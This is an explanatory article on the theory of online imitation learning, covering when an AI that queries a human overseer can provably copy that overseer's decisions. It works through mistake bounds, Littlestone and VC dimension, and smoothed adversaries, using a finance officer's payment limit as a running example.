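# Which human overseers an AI can provably learn to imitate online

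## Imitating an overseer as a learning problem

Online imitation learning is the study of systems that learn to copy a person's decisions while already making decisions in that person's place. The person is the *overseer* (also called the mentor, demonstrator or expert), and the learning system is the *imitator*. When the imitator is unsure what the overseer would do, it can ask. If this works, the imitator comes to act much as the overseer would and asks less and less often.

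Researchers in AI safety care about this because it offers a way to use a capable system that nobody fully trusts. Arbital's *Reliable prediction*, a page on a website about AI alignment, starts from a powerful but unreliable predictor of human answers to yes-or-no questions. Its users would want to rely on its predictions only where they are reliable, and on human answers everywhere else. But asking when unsure helps only if the imitator is unsure when its predictions are unreliable. Learning theory, the mathematical study of what a learner can infer from examples, has proofs that some imitators meet this requirement for some overseers under some conditions.

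### The protocol and the payment limit

Suppose a finance officer approves every payment below a certain limit and refuses the rest. The limit is a whole number of dollars between 1 and 1,024, and the officer has never told anyone what it is. An AI system now takes over the officer's inbox.

"Approve anything below 700 dollars" is a *policy*, a rule that gives an action in every case. (Other policies give only a probability for each action.) The *policy class* is the set of policies that the imitator treats as possible descriptions of the overseer, here 1,024 of them, one for each limit. *Realizability* is the assumption that the overseer's true policy is in that class. *Fully General Online Imitation Learning*, a paper from 2021, describes this as the imitator being able to conceive of the demonstrator. Realizability fails if the officer lets one favorite supplier go over the limit. It can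 still hold if the officer is bad at the job, since someone who approves fraudulent invoices below 700 dollars fits the class as well as an honest colleague does.

Plaut, Liévano-Karim and colleagues (2025), in *Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help*, set out each round in three steps:

1. A case arrives, and with it a right action that the imitator cannot see.
2. The imitator looks at the case and decides whether to make a *query*, a request to the overseer to show the right action in this case.
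3. The imitator sees the answer if it asked, and then acts.

The number of rounds is the *horizon*, written T, and whatever chooses the cases is called the *adversary*. The adversary need not be a real enemy, though a supplier who probes for the officer's limit would come close. Theorists assume the worst possible adversary because a bound that holds against it holds against every other. The adversary can see everything the imitator has done so far before it picks the next payment. It does not even have to fix the officer's limit in advance because, as *Private Online Learning against an Adaptive Adversary* (2025) points out, the answers only have to fit some policy in the class once the game is over.

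An imitator that asks the overseer every time copies the overseer perfectly but saves the overseer no work. The goal is therefore to keep both queries and mistakes low, though reducing one tends to increase the other.

### Learning on the job

In the more familiar kind of machine learning, called batch learning, a system learns a rule from a set of examples before using it. *Online Learning* (Shalev-Shwartz and Ben-David, 2014) uses papayas to explain how online learning differs. A batch learner buys a pile of papayas and tastes them all before it predicts anything. An online learner predicts how each papaya will taste, then tastes it and learns from the result. Because it makes predictions from the start, the errors it makes while learning count.

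The batch approach also assumes that future cases will resemble past ones. Suppose that last year the officer approved every payment of 300 dollars or less, refused every payment of 800 dollars or more, and saw none in between. All 500 whole-dollar limits from 301 to 800 fit this record, and it makes no difference which one the system adopts as long as invoices keep to the old pattern. But if a supplier starts billing 550 dollars, the payment is approved under some of these limits and refused under others.

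Plaut, Zhu and Russell (2024) argue in *Avoiding Catastrophe in Online Learning by Asking for Help* that a wider training set would only postpone the problem, because a sufficiently general agent will eventually meet situations that its laboratory training did not contain, and machine learning models often behave unpredictably in them. This argument rests on experience rather than a theorem, but it is hard to see how a designer could rule such situations out.

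### Full feedback, and feedback only on request

Suppose first that the officer checks every payment after the imitator has dealt with it, which is called *full feedback*. After each check, the imitator can eliminate every limit that the officer's answer rules out. How well it does then depends on how it uses the remaining limits. *Online Learning and Online Convex Optimization* (Shalev-Shwartz, 2011) compares two ways of using them.

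A naive imitator acts on any surviving limit, say the lowest. If the true limit is $1,024 and the adversary sends payments of $1, $2, $3 and so on, the imitator wrongly refuses each one, raises its assumed limit by one dollar each time, and makes 1,023 mistakes before it reaches the true limit.

The better way is to let the surviving limits vote and to follow the majority. Whenever the majority is wrong, at least half of the survivors go. A list of 1,024 can halve only ten times before a single limit is left, so the imitator makes at most 10 mistakes, whether it handles ten thousand payments or ten million. That is a *mistake bound*: a limit on how often the imitator's action differs from the overseer's, whatever the cases. For a class of N policies this method, called Halving, has the bound log₂ N. (Last year's record, which cut the list to 500, would lower the bound only from 10 to 8.)

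But an officer who checks every payment still has most of the work to do. Suppose instead that the imitator learns the right answer only when it asks. Now a wrong approval can go unnoticed, and the imitator can repeat it indefinitely. *Some Label Efficient Learning Results* (Helmbold and Panizza, 1997) shows how an adversary can exploit this. In the payments example, the adversary sends a bill for 1 dollar, which the officer would approve under every possible limit but one. If the imitator asks, the officer approves, that limit is ruled out, and the adversary moves on to 2 dollars. If the imitator approves without ever asking, the adversary can set the officer's limit to 1 dollar and send the same bill forever, making every approval a mistake. The imitator must therefore be ready to ask as many as 1,023 times, or accept that no bound on its mistakes holds for every horizon.

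A middle course is to ask at random. Suppose T is 10,000 and the imitator asks with probability one in ten whenever the surviving limits disagree, so that it makes at most 1,000 queries on average. Every such query strikes at least one limit off the list, but only a query made when the imitator's guess is wrong is sure to halve it, and for each of those the imitator makes about nine other wrong guesses without asking. Ten halvings can therefore involve up to 90 mistakes, compared with 10 under full feedback. Plaut and colleagues prove a general version in the paper that sets out the three-step protocol. If an algorithm with full feedback has regret (here, mistakes) of at most R(T), then a version that asks k times on average has regret of at most (T/k)·R(k), which in this example is 100. The 90 is lower because Helmbold and Panizza do not count a wrong guess as a mistake in a round where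 the imitator asks, since it can wait for the answer before acting.

Both figures roughly double if the horizon doubles and the number of queries stays the same. Better timing of the queries cannot fully remove this dependence on the horizon. For an unfavorable set of 1,024 policies, Helmbold and Panizza's lower bound implies that an imitator that follows the majority and queries the overseer 300 times on average will make at least 7 mistakes in expectation over 10,000 cases, and at least 740 over a million.

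*Trading off Mistakes and Don't-Know Predictions*, by Sayedi, Zadimoghaddam and Blum, studies how often an imitator must say "I don't know" if it may make only a fixed number of mistakes. The imitator is told the right answer every round, whether or not it answers. With 1,024 policies and no mistakes allowed, it may have to say "I don't know" 1,023 times, and this worst case does occur for a class of limits like the officer's. Allowing one mistake reduces the figure to about 45.

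Before its one mistake, the imitator declines only when the vote is fairly close, with at least 32 limits in the minority. Each such case removes 32 or more limits, so there can be at most 32 of them. After the mistake, fewer than 32 limits survive, so the imitator can decline whenever they disagree. It therefore declines at most 64 times in total, and a more finely tuned threshold lowers this to 45. Allowing four mistakes lowers it to 20, and with ten allowed the imitator never has to decline. Allowing the first mistake reduces the number of declined cases far more than allowing any later one. No learning algorithm can determine whether the company can afford that first mistake, because that depends on the company's payments.

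### Regret and how fast it grows

A mistake bound presupposes realizability. Without it, no policy in the class may match the officer exactly, and it would be unfair to demand that the imitator do so. The usual measure is then *regret*, the imitator's total loss minus that of the best single policy in the class Π:

$$\text{Regret}_T=\sum_{t=1}^{T}\ell(a_t,y_t)-\min_{\pi\in\Pi}\sum_{t=1}^{T}\ell(\pi(x_t),y_t)$$

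Here x is the case, y is the right action, a is the action the imitator took, and the loss ℓ is 1 for a mistake and 0 otherwise. If the best limit disagrees with the officer on 200 payments and the imitator disagrees on 350, the regret is 150. Under realizability the second sum is zero, so regret is the number of the imitator's mistakes.

Assuming realizability makes the bound much smaller. Without assuming that the answers come from the class, Shalev-Shwartz gives a bound of √(½·T·ln N) on the expected regret of an imitator that has full feedback and chooses at random between actions. With 1,024 limits and 10,000 payments, that bound is about 186, compared with 10 for Halving when the officer does have a limit.

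Scarce feedback also raises regret in this setting. *Online Learning with Sublinear Best-Action Queries* (Russo, Celli and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of a platform that moderates T posts automatically and can send only k of them to human reviewers. Each query reveals the best action before the system acts, and regret is measured against the best fixed action in hindsight. If the system also gets full feedback after each decision, the lowest achievable regret grows like the smaller of √T and T/k. If its only feedback comes from the queries, the lowest achievable regret grows like the smaller of T/√k and T²/k². For 10,000 posts and 1,000 reviews, these are 10 and 100, ignoring constant factors.

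Authors also differ over whom to compare the imitator with. Plaut, Zhu and Russell compare it with the overseer, who may be far from optimal. *Golden Handcuffs make safer AI agents* (2026) bounds an agent's regret relative to its best mentor. The agent hands control to a trusted mentor when further optimization looks risky. Low regret of this kind means only that the system does about as well as the people it defers to, so a system that imitates a reckless overseer can be just as reckless and still have no regret.

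In most of the theory, the goal is *sublinear* regret, meaning that the total may grow, but more slowly than T, so the average per case goes to zero. A stricter goal is *subconstant* regret, where the total itself goes to zero as T grows. The table uses √T and 1/√T, respectively, as examples.

| Horizon T | Sublinear: total | Sublinear: average per case | Subconstant: total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 10 | 0.1 | 0.1 |
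| 10,000 | 100 | 0.01 | 0.01 |
| 1,000,000 | 1,000 | 0.001 | 0.001 |

The last two columns match because 1/√T is √T divided by T. Subconstant regret requires total regret to approach zero as T grows, whereas sublinear regret requires this only of the average. A thousand wrong decisions in a million may be acceptable when ordering office supplies, but not when any one of them could bankrupt the company, which is why Plaut and colleagues aim for subconstant regret.

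Total regret can be smaller over a longer horizon because an imitator set up for a million cases uses more cautious settings from the first case than one set up for a hundred. Within a single run, later cases do not undo the damage done in earlier ones. Total regret depends on how much harm each mistake does as well as on the number of mistakes. An imitator could make 100 mistakes over 10,000 cases and still have a total regret of 0.01, if each mistake adds only 0.0001.

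### Why some restriction is unavoidable

Now suppose the officer decides each payment by tossing a fair coin, and no two payments are alike. Past answers then carry no information about the next one. Plaut and colleagues note that an agent can do no better than guess at random, so over 10,000 payments it will be wrong about 5,000 times. Asking the officer about a payment helps only with that payment, so 1,000 queries leave 9,000 guesses and about 4,500 mistakes.

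Realizability, the assumption that the policy class contains the overseer, does not by itself limit the imitator's mistakes. One can always satisfy it by putting every possible rule in the class, including the one that matches the coin tosses exactly. With 10,000 different payments there are 2^10,000 possible rules, so the Halving bound is 10,000 mistakes in 10,000 rounds, which guarantees nothing. To give a useful bound, the class must also exclude most other behavior.

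A small class of policies is not enough either if the right answers need not come from a policy in the class. Shalev-Shwartz recounts Cover's argument with just two policies, "always approve" and "always refuse". The adversary waits for the imitator to act and then declares the opposite action right. The imitator is wrong all 10,000 times, while the better of the two policies is wrong at most 5,000 times, so the regret is at least 5,000. If the adversary has to commit to an answer before the imitator makes a random choice, the imitator can keep its expected regret to at most about 59.

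Anyone who claims that an imitator will do well therefore has four questions to answer:

1. Which overseers does the claim cover? A thousand possible limits are easy and all conceivable rules are hopeless. Between them lie infinite classes, some learnable and some not, which theorists sort with measures such as the Littlestone dimension, the depth of the largest tree of cases on which an adversary can force a mistake at every step.
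2. Which sequences of cases does it cover? The adversary may have a free hand, or it may be a *smoothed* adversary, which chooses only a spread-out distribution and leaves the exact case to chance.
3. How many queries does the imitator need, and does their share of all cases go to zero as the horizon grows?
4. What does one mistake cost? A wrongly refused invoice means an apology and a late payment. A *catastrophe* is an error that no amount of good conduct afterwards can repair.

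## Littlestone dimension and the number of mistakes

Halving's bound of log₂ N depends only on how many policies the class contains, so it guarantees nothing for an infinite class and can be much too high for a finite one. Suppose a company has 1,024 suppliers and the officer approves payments to exactly one of them. That makes 1,024 possible policies, so the bound is again 10. But an imitator that refuses every payment until the officer overrules it makes at most one mistake, because the first correction identifies the approved supplier. A better measure is the number of mistakes an adversary can force the imitator to make. *Learning Quickly When Irrelevant Attributes Abound* (Littlestone, 1988) showed how to calculate this number exactly, assuming that the officer checks every decision.

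### Mistake trees

A *mistake tree* is a plan for the adversary. The tree starts at the top with a case, say a payment of 512 dollars, and two branches lead down from it, one for each answer the officer might give. Each branch leads to another case with two branches of its own, and so on. The tree has depth d if every path from top to bottom passes through exactly d cases. It then has 2^d paths, each a list of d cases with an answer to each. The tree is valid for a policy class if, for every path, some policy in the class gives all the answers on that path.

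The *Littlestone dimension* of a class is the depth of its deepest valid tree. If the class has valid trees of every depth, the dimension is infinite. (The name comes from Ben-David, Pál and Shalev-Shwartz, in *Agnostic Online Learning*; Littlestone wrote only of the "optimal mistake bound".)

Every path through the tree must match some policy in the class. In the favored-supplier class, any supplier can be at the root of a tree of depth one, since the officer might approve or refuse it. A tree of depth two would need another case below "approve" with both answers still possible. But only one policy approves the first supplier, so that approval fixes the answer to every other case. No tree of depth two exists, so the dimension is 1.

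The dimension is at most log₂ N, where N is the number of policies. A tree of depth d has 2^d paths, and each path needs a policy that fits it. Any two paths have opposite answers at the case where they split, so no policy can fit both, and the tree needs at least 2^d policies.

### Littlestone's theorem

Littlestone proved that the best mistake bound any deterministic imitator can have (one that tosses no coins) is exactly the dimension of the class.

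One half of the proof is a strategy for the adversary. The adversary takes a valid tree of depth d and sends the case at the top. The officer's answer is always the opposite of the imitator's, and the adversary follows the branch with the officer's answer to the next case. After d rounds the imitator has made d mistakes. The officer can answer this way because some policy in the class gives exactly the answers on the path taken, and that policy can be the officer's.

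The other half is an imitator that never makes more than d mistakes. Littlestone called it the *Standard Optimal Algorithm*. It keeps a list of the policies that fit every answer so far, and handles each new case as follows:

1. It splits the list into the policies that would approve and the policies that would refuse.
2. It works out the Littlestone dimension of each part.
3. It takes the action of the part with the higher dimension.
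4. When the officer's answer arrives, it keeps only the part that agrees.

Suppose the whole list has dimension d. If both parts also had dimension d, each would have a valid tree of depth d, and joining the two trees under the present case would give the whole list a valid tree of depth d + 1, which is impossible. So at least one part has dimension d − 1 or less. If the imitator is wrong, the part that survives has a dimension no higher than the other's, so each mistake lowers the dimension by at least one. At dimension zero only one policy remains, because two different policies would disagree about some case and so give a tree of depth one. From then on the imitator makes no mistakes.

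Halving differs from the Standard Optimal Algorithm only in following the part with more policies, and this can lead it to make an extra mistake. Littlestone gives an example with nine policies, which one can read as rules about eight suppliers, A to H. Five policies approve a single supplier each, from A to E. The other four all approve F, and of these one also approves G, one H, one both and one neither. When a payment to F arrives, five of the nine policies refuse it, so Halving refuses. If the officer approves, the four policies that approve F remain, and the adversary can force a mistake on each of G and H, for a total of three. The Standard Optimal Algorithm approves the payment, because the four policies have dimension 2 and the five have dimension 1. If the officer refuses, it can make at most one more mistake.

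The theorem doesn't limit when the mistakes happen. As Littlestone points out, an adversary can repeat one easy case as often as it likes before it sends anything new. An imitator with a bound of 10 might make two mistakes in its first week and the other eight after ten million correct decisions. A long run without mistakes is therefore no sign that the learning is over. The dimension of the surviving list is a better guide, since it limits how many mistakes the imitator can still make.

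Tossing coins doesn't help the imitator much either. Ben-David and colleagues note that even if the adversary has to fix the officer's answer before the coin lands, it can still force d/2 mistakes on average by following a random path down the tree. *Optimal Prediction Using Expert Advice and Randomized Littlestone Dimension* (Filmus, Hanneke and colleagues, 2022) gives the exact average an adversary can force against such imitators. It is half the greatest average depth of a valid tree, where paths may differ in length and the average is over random walks from the top. For the 1,024 payment limits, this is exactly 5.

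### One limit, in dollars and in real numbers

Only 1,023 payment amounts can distinguish the officer's possible limits, because the officer would refuse a payment of 1,024 dollars under every limit from 1 to 1,024. The deepest tree is a binary search that starts at 512 dollars, where either answer leaves 512 possible limits. The next case, 256 or 768 dollars, leaves 256 limits, and after ten cases a single limit remains. The tree has 1,024 paths, one for each limit, so the dimension is 10. Daga and Ramu (2026) state the general rule in *How many mistakes does it take to learn an interval?* that c limits have dimension log₂ c, rounded down, so 1,000 limits would have dimension 9.

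If the officer's limit can be any whole number of cents up to 1,024 dollars, there are 102,400 limits and the dimension rises to 16. Each doubling of the precision adds one mistake. It follows that if the limit and the payments can be any real numbers, there is no end to the mistakes. The adversary sends the midpoint of the range in which the limit may still lie, and the officer contradicts the imitator. That halves the range, but half of an interval still contains infinitely many limits. The imitator can be wrong about every payment it ever sees, although the officer follows a fixed rule with only one number in it. Montasser, Shetty and Zhivotovskiy (2025), in *Beyond Worst-Case Online Classification*, use this class to show how pessimistic the worst case is. (Its VC dimension, the measure that governs batch learning, is just 1.)

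A computer that stores amounts of money in cents as 64-bit numbers can represent at most 2^64 different amounts, so the bound for a single limit is at most 64 mistakes. The bound can be much larger for policies with many numbers in them. A policy that takes b bits to write down belongs to a class of at most 2^b policies, which gives a bound of b mistakes. For a neural network with a billion 16-bit weights, that is 16 billion mistakes, which is too many for the bound to be useful.

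Some classes of infinite dimension still allow a weaker guarantee, in which the bound on mistakes depends on the overseer. If an officer's limit can be any whole number of dollars, no single bound holds for all officers. But an imitator that searches ever larger ranges will make roughly 2·log₂ L mistakes for an officer whose limit is L, or about 20 for a limit of 1,000 dollars. *An Order-Theoretic Characterization of Consistent Inductive Inference* (2026) distinguishes these bounds from Littlestone's uniform bound. Overseer-dependent bounds exist whenever the class is a countable union of classes of finite dimension.

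The usual remedy for real numbers is a *margin*, a gap around the overseer's dividing line in which no cases fall. If no payment ever comes within a dollar of the limit, the imitator needs to consider only the 512 limits at 1, 3, 5 and so on up to 1,023 dollars. One of these lies within a dollar of the true limit, so it gives the same answer as the officer on every payment that can arrive. Halving on these 512 limits makes at most 9 mistakes.

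Assuming a margin means assuming that no payment falls too close to the overseer's limit, and a supplier who is probing for the limit will break that assumption. Montasser and colleagues prove a bound that still holds in this case. For 10,000 payments, the expected number of mistakes is at most about 269 plus the number of payments within a dollar of the limit. The supplier could put all 10,000 there. How serious that is depends on how much harm a wrong decision does when a payment is, for example, 40 cents over the limit.

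### Bands, checklists and scores

An officer might approve only payments between a lower and an upper limit. Until this year, theorists knew the Littlestone dimension of the class of such rules only up to a constant factor. Daga and Ramu found the exact value, which is 18 when there are 1,023 possible amounts. The obvious imitator refuses every payment until the officer approves one, then searches for the two limits separately. It can make 19 mistakes, one more than the optimum. If the first payment is for 512 dollars and the officer approves it, the imitator has already made one mistake, and each limit still has 512 possible values, so finding each can take nine more mistakes. The Standard Optimal Algorithm approves that first payment, because approval by the officer would leave a class of dimension 18 and refusal a class of dimension at most 17. Daga and Ramu also give an optimal imitator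 that takes very little time per round. On random payments it makes more mistakes on average than the obvious imitator, so anyone who does not expect an adversary may prefer the obvious one.

A checklist is closer to what a company would write down. Suppose the payment system records 1,024 yes-or-no facts about each payment (new supplier, round sum, no purchase order and so on), and the officer refuses any payment that shows at least one of three warning signs. The imitator does not know which three facts the officer looks for. There are about 179 million lists of up to three facts, so Halving makes at most 27 mistakes. By Littlestone's lower bound, an adversary can force any imitator to make at least 24. However, Halving has to evaluate up to 179 million lists for every payment.

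Littlestone's paper also gives a method called Winnow, which needs much less computation. It keeps one weight for each fact, starting at 1. For each payment, it adds up the weights of the facts that hold and refuses if the sum is above 512. It doubles those weights after a wrong approval and sets them to zero after a wrong refusal.

The three real warning signs never lose weight, because a refusal is wrong only if none of them was present. Every wrong approval doubles the weight of at least one of the three. A weight doubles only when it is part of a sum of at most 512, so no weight can grow past 1,024. Each of the three can therefore double at most ten times, which allows at most 30 wrong approvals. The total of all weights starts at 1,024, each wrong approval adds at most 512, and each wrong refusal removes at least 512. Since the total can't fall below zero, wrong refusals can outnumber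 wrong approvals by at most two, so Winnow makes at most 30 + 32 = 62 mistakes. That is a little over twice as many as Halving makes in the worst case, but Winnow needs only a tiny fraction of the computation.

Many decisions rest on a score instead. The officer might give points for the amount, the age of the supplier's account and the missing paperwork, weight them, add them up, and refuse when the total is too high. If even one of these factors can be any real number, the class of scoring rules includes the real-valued limits, so its dimension is infinite. Ben-David and colleagues make it finite by scaling the cases and the weights to length at most 1 and requiring every score to be at least a margin µ away from the dividing line. The dimension is then 1/µ², which is 100 for a margin of 0.1 and 10,000 for a margin of 0.01, however many factors the score has. The Perceptron, a simple algorithm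 from 1958 that adjusts its weights after each mistake, achieves a mistake bound of this size.

Montasser and colleagues compare the Perceptron's bound with another, which grows in proportion to the number of ingredients times log(1/µ). For ten ingredients and a margin of 0.01, this second bound is about 46 mistakes, ignoring constant factors, while the Perceptron's is 10,000. The Perceptron's bound is lower when there are a million ingredients.

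All of this also holds when there are more than two actions. In a mistake tree for many actions, the two branches below a case carry two different actions. The imitator's action matches at most one of them, so the adversary can always take the other. At most one action can leave survivors of full dimension, so the Standard Optimal Algorithm works as before. If the officer passes middling payments to an auditor, there are 524,800 possible pairs of limits and hence at most 19 mistakes. However, the imitator may make many more mistakes if it is told only that its action was wrong and doesn't see the right one. Daga and Ramu cite a proof by Long that with K actions this can multiply the number of mistakes by roughly K·ln K, which is about 460 for a hundred actions.

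*Online Learning of Neural Networks* (Daniely, Mehalel and Mossel, 2025) covers overseers whose policy is a neural network with any number of possible actions. Each neuron is a scoring rule that outputs only yes or no. If every neuron in the first layer has a margin, there is a finite mistake bound that does not depend on the number of actions. But for some networks with small margins, every imitator makes a number of mistakes that is exponential in the number of inputs.

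Further assumptions reduce the bound on mistakes, but the result is useful only if the margins are wide. If the network's output depends on only k combinations of the inputs, the bound is about (1.5/γ)^(k+2), where γ is the margin. With k = 3, this is 243 for a margin of 0.5 and about 760,000 for a margin of 0.1. If every neuron has margin γ, the bound for a network of depth 3 grows like 1/γ^14, which is about 16,000 for a margin of 0.5 and 100 trillion for a margin of 0.1.

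### What the best imitator costs to compute

A class is learnable in Littlestone's sense if its dimension is finite, but a program may not be able to learn it in a reasonable time. *Online Learnability* (Shalev-Shwartz, 2009) gives the example of all functions that can be written in 100 characters of C++, which have a Littlestone dimension of at most 500. If an overseer's policy fits in such a program, an imitator can learn it with at most 500 mistakes, but an imitator that polls every candidate would have to run roughly 2^500 programs for each case.

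The Standard Optimal Algorithm is hard to run because it must compute the Littlestone dimension of two sets of policies in every round. Kozachinskiy and Steifer (2024) review this difficulty in *Simple Online Learning with Consistent Oracle*. Under standard assumptions, no algorithm can compute the dimension of a finite class, given in full as a table, in time polynomial in the size of the table. For some infinite classes of programs, the dimension is finite but no computer program can carry out the Standard Optimal Algorithm.

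A better algorithm cannot always get around this. *Computational-Statistical Tradeoffs from NP-hardness* (2025) describes classes that an imitator can learn with a single mistake if it may compute for an exponentially long time in each round, and derives a trade-off between time and mistakes from the hardness of NP problems. The trade-off can also be milder. For certain ways of dividing a network of n nodes in two, *Efficient Algorithms for Learning and Compressing Monophonic Halfspaces in Graphs* (2025) gives a fast method that makes on the order of d·log n mistakes, and another that takes 2^d times as long but makes on the order of d + log n, where d is a parameter of the network. With d = 20 and a million nodes, the second method takes about a million times as long and reduces the number of mistakes from about 400 to about 40.

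In practice, machine learning systems search for a policy that fits the data rather than computing Littlestone dimensions. In *Online Learning and Solving Infinite Games with an ERM Oracle*, Assos and colleagues (2023) therefore asked what an imitator can achieve using only a routine that does this fitting. In the simplest version, the imitator gives the routine the officer's answers so far, and the routine returns some policy in the class that agrees with them. Theorists call this routine a *consistency oracle*. The imitator knows the dimension of the class but not which policies are in it.

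The naive imitator of the previous section acts on whatever policy comes back, and it made 1,023 mistakes on a class of dimension 10. Kozachinskiy and Steifer's imitator instead takes a vote among a selection of the policies it received after earlier mistakes. This takes little time and guarantees a finite number of mistakes for every class of finite dimension, but that number is exponential in the dimension. Kozachinskiy and Steifer prove that some exponential growth is unavoidable.

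| Littlestone dimension | Mistakes with full knowledge of the class | Minimum with a consistency oracle (3^d) | Kozachinskiy and Steifer's guarantee (order of 256^d) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 3 | 256 |
| 5 | 5 | 243 | 10^12 |
| 10 | 10 | 59,049 | 10^24 |

A slightly weaker lower bound has a short proof. For dimension 10, the adversary picks any 2,047 cases, contradicts the imitator on each one, and each time reveals a policy that fits the answers so far. It reveals at most 2,047 policies, and log₂ 2,047 is less than 11, so their dimension is at most 10. The adversary has therefore stayed within the dimension limit while forcing 2,047 mistakes.

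Even with a stronger fitting routine and a randomized imitator, the expected number of mistakes is still on the order of 2^d. *Tradeoffs between Mistakes and ERM Oracle Calls* (Attias, Hanneke and Ramaswami) proves this for an imitator that can submit any cases with any answers, including invented ones, and get back the policy with the fewest errors. The proof uses a limit on a hidden ordering of the cases. The adversary draws each new case from a region so small that no finite number of earlier calls could have hit it, so the imitator has no information about the case and is wrong half the time.

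The exponential penalty disappears if the imitator can see all the cases, without their answers, before it starts. This applies to an imitator working through a backlog of invoices, but not to one that handles invoices as they come in. Imitation is harder when policies leave some cases undecided, as scoring rules with a margin do for cases inside the margin. Attias and colleagues construct classes of such partial policies with dimension 1 on which any imitator that relies on a fitting routine makes a number of mistakes proportional to the horizon. The Perceptron avoids this problem because it was designed for one particular class.

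The newest results measure regret for overseers who fit no policy in the class exactly. Earlier methods kept regret near its best possible growth in T, but needed on the order of T^(2^d) calls to the fitting routine, even ignoring a constant in the exponent. For 10,000 payments and dimension 10, that number has about 4,100 digits. In *Regret-Oracle Complexity Tradeoffs in Agnostic Online Learning*, Attias, Hanneke and Ramaswami (2026) reduced this to roughly T² calls for a class like the payment limits, or 100 million, by discarding every hypothetical sequence of answers as soon as no policy could have produced it. The routine only has to report whether any policy fits. They also show that if an imitator makes Q calls and Q is well below √T, its regret is at least on the order of T/Q, even for some classes of dimension 1. With 100 calls over a million cases, this lower bound is about 10,000.

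All these lower bounds apply to an imitator that can access the class only through a fitting routine. A designer who can write down the overseer's possible policies, as with limits and checklists, may have a fast method that makes few mistakes, but one who trains a large network on the overseer's past decisions usually cannot write them down. Kozachinskiy and Steifer think the number of mistakes may turn out to be polynomial in the dimension in practice, but their lower bound rules this out in the worst case for imitators limited to a fitting routine, so no general proof is possible for such imitators.

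## Smoothed adversaries and VC dimension

To keep forcing mistakes about a real-valued payment limit, the adversary must choose payments with unlimited precision. After 40 mistakes, the next payment has to fall in a gap less than a billionth of a dollar wide. An adversary whose choices include a little random error would soon start to miss the gap. Once the adversary's precision is limited, the relevant measure is the VC dimension of the policy class, which is finite for many classes whose Littlestone dimension is infinite.

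### VC dimension

A policy class *shatters* a set of cases if, for every way of marking the cases "approve" or "refuse", some policy in the class gives those answers. The *VC dimension* (after Vapnik and Chervonenkis) is the size of the largest set that the class shatters. Payment limits shatter any single amount, since the limit can be above or below it. They can't shatter two amounts, because any limit that approves the larger also approves the smaller. So their VC dimension is 1, even when limits and payments can be any real numbers. Rules that approve amounts between two limits have VC dimension 2, because any such rule that approves the lowest and highest of three amounts also approves the middle one. Scoring rules with 20 ingredients have VC dimension 21, one for each weight and one for the cutoff.

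The VC dimension is never larger than the Littlestone dimension, since we can turn any shattered set into a mistake tree by presenting the set's cases in the same order on every branch. It can be far smaller, because in most mistake trees the next case depends on the last answer.

A class with a small VC dimension can answer a set of cases in relatively few ways. For a class of VC dimension d, the number of patterns of answers on m cases grows no faster than m^d. On 10,000 different payments, for example, limits produce only 10,001 of the 2^10,000 conceivable patterns, one for each place where the limit can fall. An imitator that saw all 10,000 amounts in advance could therefore run Halving on those patterns and make at most 13 mistakes. Real-valued limits are hard to learn online only because the imitator does not know which amounts will come. In batch learning, finite VC dimension suffices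 because all cases are independent draws from one distribution. The remaining question is how much of that independence an online imitator needs.

### Limiting the adversary's aim

Smoothed analysis began as an explanation of why the simplex method, an algorithm for optimization problems, is fast in practice although contrived inputs make it extremely slow. Such inputs are so delicate that a little random noise ruins them. Haghtalab, Roughgarden and Shetty (2021), in *Smoothed Analysis with Adaptive Adversaries*, apply the idea to online learning. Their adversary still sees everything that has happened so far, but it chooses only a distribution D for the next case, and D must be *σ-smooth*. This means that for every set A of cases,

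$$\Pr_{x\sim D}[x\in A]\;\le\;\frac{1}{\sigma}\,\Pr_{x\sim\mu}[x\in A]$$

where μ is a fixed *base distribution* and σ is a number between 0 and 1.

Suppose the base distribution spreads payments evenly between 0 and 1,024 dollars. If σ is 1, the adversary has no choice, and every payment is an independent draw from the base. If σ is 0.01, it can make any set of payments up to 100 times as likely as under the base. It can then put every payment inside a 10.24-dollar window of its choosing, but not inside a narrower one. As σ approaches zero, the restriction disappears. The definition also covers an adversary that can pick any of 1,024 whole-dollar amounts exactly, with a base that gives each amount the same probability and σ equal to 1/1,024.

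### From an infinite class to a finite list

As before, the officer checks every decision. Take 10,000 payments, σ = 0.01, and an officer whose limit can be any real number up to 1,024 dollars but stays the same throughout. The argument that Haghtalab and colleagues build on has four steps:

1. Replace the infinite class with a finite list. Here 10,000 limits are enough, spaced 10.24 cents apart. The first listed limit at or above the officer's can disagree with the officer only about payments in the gap between them. Under the base distribution, a payment falls in that gap with a probability of at most 1 in 10,000.
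2. Transfer this to the adversary's distributions. The adversary can make the gap at most 100 times as likely, so each payment falls in it with a probability of at most 1 percent.
3. Add up the disagreements. Over 10,000 payments, the listed limit differs from the officer at most 100 times on average.
4. Let the listed limits vote.

Halving would not work for the vote, because it would strike out the best limit at its first disagreement with the officer. The imitator instead gives each of the 10,000 limits a weight of 1, halves that weight after each wrong vote, and follows the heavier side. Whenever the imitator is wrong, at least half of the total weight is on the wrong side, so the total falls by at least a quarter. After M mistakes the total is at most 10,000·(3/4)^M. It is also at least 2^−m, the weight of a limit with m wrong votes, so M is at most 2.41·(m + log₂ 10,000). If a limit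 averages 100 wrong votes, the imitator averages at most about 273 mistakes.

The same steps work for any class of VC dimension d. For every ε, such a class has a *cover* of at most (41/ε)^d policies. This is a list that contains, for each policy in the class, one that disagrees with it with a probability of at most ε under the base distribution. The expected number of mistakes is then of order d·log(1/ε) + εT/σ, and setting ε = 1/T gives a bound of order

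$$d\log T+\frac{1}{\sigma}$$

A finer list gives a better bound. With a million limits about a tenth of a cent apart, the best limit differs from the officer at most once on average, and the bound falls from 273 mistakes to about 50. In general, setting ε = σ/T gives a bound of order d·log(T/σ), because the bound grows only logarithmically with the length of the list.

These figures assume that the officer's limit is fixed before the first payment. An adversary that waits until the end to set the limit can choose the gap where the most payments landed. Haghtalab and colleagues handle this by comparing the adversary's payments with a large pool of independent draws. When the adversary picks a window with probability σ under the base, one can draw k payments from the base and use one that lands in the window. This fails only if none do, which has probability (1 − σ)^k. With k = 1,833, a pool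 of about 18 million independent draws contains all 10,000 of the adversary's payments, except with a probability of about 1 in 10,000. Each tenth-of-a-cent gap contains about 18 of these draws on average, and the chance that any of the million gaps contains 50 or more is under 1 percent. So even against this adversary, the imitator makes at most 166 mistakes with 99 percent probability.

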